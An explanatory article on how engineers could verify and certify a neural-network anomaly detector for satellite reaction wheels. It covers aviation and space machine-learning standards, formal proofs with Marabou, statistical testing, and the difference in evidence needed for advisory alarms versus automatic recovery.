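The preference for stability is practical, because engineers can check it with only a correct example and a tolerance. Checking correctness requires a formal rule for the right answer, and engineers often use a network because nobody can write that rule down. Rules that cover part of the problem, such as "turn away from nearby traffic", are a useful compromise. Bearing specialists could help engineers write similar rules for the wheel, as they could for the proved regions.

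### Networks that steer a spacecraft

A learned controller is harder to verify than a detector because its output affects its next input. If a network fires a thruster during docking, the spacecraft moves, and its new position becomes part of the network's next input. Engineers therefore have to prove that the whole sequence of commands, not just one, avoids a collision, which also requires a model of how the spacecraft moves.

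Kouvaros and colleagues note that properties of this kind are often undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. Researchers therefore usually limit the proof to a fixed number of steps. Even then, small overestimates accumulate. If each step widens the calculated set of possible positions by a further 5% relative to the true set, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, and the analysis can fail to rule out a collision even when the docking is safe.

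The wheel detector avoids this difficulty as long as it only informs people, because its output does not affect the friction it measures. If the satellite changed the wheel's speed in response to an alarm, later measurements would depend on earlier outputs, and a proof about single runs would no longer cover the whole system.

### The draft aviation standard

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are preparing a joint document on machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Someone from Thales co-chairs EUROCAE's working group. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December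 2026.

The wording on stability is therefore not final. Cofer's outline of an earlier draft asks developers to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour, under three headings:

- Generalisation is the response to inputs that lie between the training examples.
- Stability is the response to small disturbances around the training examples.
- Robustness is the response to inputs near the edge of the operating conditions.

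Longuet and colleagues use "local robustness" for what Cofer calls stability. Their proofs also provide some evidence about generalisation, since the proved regions contain many histograms that no training run produced. Robustness in Cofer's sense would require tests under conditions such as extreme temperatures or spin rates, and Longuet and colleagues report no such tests.

The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The wheel's networks meet both conditions. Aviation assigns functions a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue also covers functions only up to level C, where a failure would be "major" at worst.

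The draft's unit of assurance matters even more for the wheel detector. The unit consists of one or more models together with "the ML data processing required for their execution", which for the wheel would almost certainly include the changepoint search and the construction of the histograms. A proof about the two networks would then cover only part of the unit, and the developers would need separate evidence for those steps. They would also have to show that the software on the target hardware keeps the properties of the trained model, which a proof about exact real numbers does not show by itself.

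Aviation has accepted formal proof for conventional software since 2011, through a supplement to its main software standard, DO-178C. For machine learning, Cofer lists formal methods as one way to justify the claim that a network has no unintended behaviour, alongside ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing. He considers this feasible for networks with few numerical inputs, all with known limits, and would allow such networks up to level A. The draft is more cautious and stops at level C. The wheel's histograms seem to fit his description, with about 36 inputs that each lie between 0 and 1.

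Developers cannot tell from acceptance in principle how much proof is enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify machine learning in aircraft with confidence.

### EASA's guidance and the rules for space

EASA began publishing guidance on machine learning before ForMuLA. Its current concept paper, Issue 2 from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that collaborate with them (Level 2). The ForMuLA partners concluded that formal methods can help meet some of the concept paper's main objectives, including those on stability and robustness, but they did not recommend particular tools. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 for comment, which adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement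 learning and symbolic AI.

Concept papers are not law, but EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves hybrid AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The wheel detector comes from a project on hybrid AI, so the first proposal might not clearly cover even an aircraft version, though the developers could argue that only the networks are machine learning and that the friction equation and thresholds are ordinary software.

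EASA does not regulate satellites. European space projects usually follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which also has a handbook on machine learning that gives advice but sets no requirements. An ECSS standard becomes binding when a customer, such as ESA, writes it into a contract.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Binding | Applies to spacecraft |
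|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No | No |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | No | No |
| EASA regulations on AI | Proposal | Not yet | No |
| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Published guidance | No | Yes |
| ECSS standards | In use | If the contract requires them | Yes |

The customer and the manufacturer would therefore have to agree on what evidence is sufficient for the wheel detector. They could use the aviation draft's definition of the assured unit, which would prevent the manufacturer from presenting a proof about the networks as a proof about the detector.

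### A worked claim: noise will not hide anomaly C

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that noise below a certain level will not hide anomaly C. Before anyone can support this claim, it needs a more exact form:

If a wheel has anomaly C and the added noise is Gaussian with strength at most ε₀, the detector reports an anomaly with probability at least 1 − δ.

The claim specifies a kind of noise and allows a small chance of failure δ, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Any alarm satisfies the claim, even one that names the wrong anomaly, which makes the argument shorter. If the initial thresholds misclassify the run as anomaly B, the operator still gets an alarm, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that those thresholds let the run through. A claim that the detector reports anomaly C specifically would require that proof too.

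| Step in the argument | Support it needs | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in orbit is of the assumed kind and stays below ε₀ | Measurements from similar wheels in orbit, and a check of the noise level on board | Nothing |
| Simulated wheels with anomaly C resemble real ones | Comparison with worn wheels on a test bench or in orbit | Nothing |
| The noise leaves the C histogram inside a stated region | Random samples with a confidence bound, or a proof about the changepoint search | Ten noisy copies per series |
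| The network never outputs "no C" in that region | A proof from Marabou | Proofs for C1 and C3, none for C2 |
| The program on board gives the same verdicts | A margin for rounding, a comparison with the Python version, protection against bit flips | Nothing |

The published C1 region is too narrow for the third and fourth steps, because its limits on the weighted sum exclude 11% of the C1 histograms even before anyone adds noise. Its guarantee is also stronger than this claim requires, since the manufacturer only has to exclude "no C" and a change from C1 to C2 does no harm. Marabou could search for a larger region that covers all three urgency levels and never leads to "no C".

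The envelopes from ten copies cannot support the third step, because they may leave out histograms that the noise can produce. Each envelope also covers only one series, while the claim is about every wheel with anomaly C. A better test would simulate 3,000 new wheels with the anomaly, add noise of strength ε₀ once to each, and count the histograms that fall outside the region. If none did, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such wheels would produce a histogram outside it.

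For the last step, the manufacturer could run the Python version and the on-board program on 10,000 noisy series. If the verdicts never differed, the rate of differences would be below 0.03%, again with 95% confidence. The chances of failure add up to at most

0.1% + 0% + 0.03% = 0.13%

where the zero is Marabou's contribution. Each of the two statistical results has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 90%, not 95%. The other two steps have no number at all. If real wheels differ from simulated ones, or the noise in orbit comes in bursts, the figure of 0.13% doesn't apply.

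If the claim covered only Gaussian noise, the manufacturer could skip the proof and count the anomalies that the complete on-board program misses in the same 3,000 noisy series. This test would cover the third, fourth and fifth steps, apart from bit flips. The proof would be more useful if the claim also covered a sensor fault of unknown shape. Engineers might then be able to calculate how far the fault can shift the histogram, and Marabou could check every histogram within that distance.

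The experiments by Longuet and colleagues also suggest that ε₀ has to be low, because stronger Gaussian noise made missed anomalies more likely. The manufacturer could start with weak noise and increase it until one of the steps fails. The highest noise level at which all the steps hold would be the ε₀ in the claim, and the customer could compare it with the noise on a real satellite.

### An alarm for people or an automatic response

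The evidence a customer should demand depends on what happens after the alarm. EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. An alarm that helps ground staff decide what to do would be Level 1. Software that switched off the wheel by itself would be Level 2 if people supervised it, and Level 3 if they had little or no chance to intervene, for example while the satellite was out of contact.

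An advisory alarm leaves the decision to act with staff, so a false alarm takes up their time. A missed fault leaves the satellite about as well protected as it would be without the detector, provided that its ordinary thresholds still work and staff still check the friction data. If they stop checking because they trust the detector, a missed fault becomes more serious. The manufacturer should therefore show the rates of both errors and demonstrate that a detector crash cannot disturb other onboard software.

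For functions whose failure has only minor effects, Cofer suggests that developers could treat a network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements, perhaps adding a description of its data, architecture and operating conditions. By that standard, the proofs for the wheel already exceed what an advisory alarm would need. The lack of tests on real wheels would be a larger gap.

Automatic recovery makes false alarms the more serious of the two errors in many cases, because a false alarm can then do damage. The four-wheel satellite in the earlier example would have a false alarm about every two days. If each one switched off a healthy wheel for good, the satellite would lose its spare after about two days. After four or five days it would have only two wheels, too few to control all three axes.

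To limit wrong recoveries to one in ten years, the detector could make only one such error in about 88,000 windows, so the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1.9% to about 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 260,000 healthy runs with no false alarms, probably more than 200 times as many as the validation set contains. The detector could process them on a laptop in about seven hours, but the simulator would have to reproduce the rare kinds of healthy behaviour that cause false alarms.

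The proofs would also need a different focus, because the most important property for automatic recovery is that a small disturbance never turns "nominal" into an anomaly. The robustness experiments included few nominal series and did not cover the thresholds that cause about half of the false alarms. The manufacturer would also have to analyse the recovery itself, including whether the satellite can switch a wheel back on after a mistake and what happens if a real fault occurs during the switch.

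Engineers can reduce this burden by not relying on the network alone. In the Collins and Boeing collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a separate monitor assesses the network's plan and can switch to a conventional backup planner. The team also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. On a satellite, the network could warn the ground early, but automatically switching off a wheel would also require friction to cross a simple threshold. A false alarm from the network could then switch off a wheel only if the threshold check was also wrong. The automatic response would come later, however, because the network is meant to detect faults before friction is high enough to cross such a threshold.
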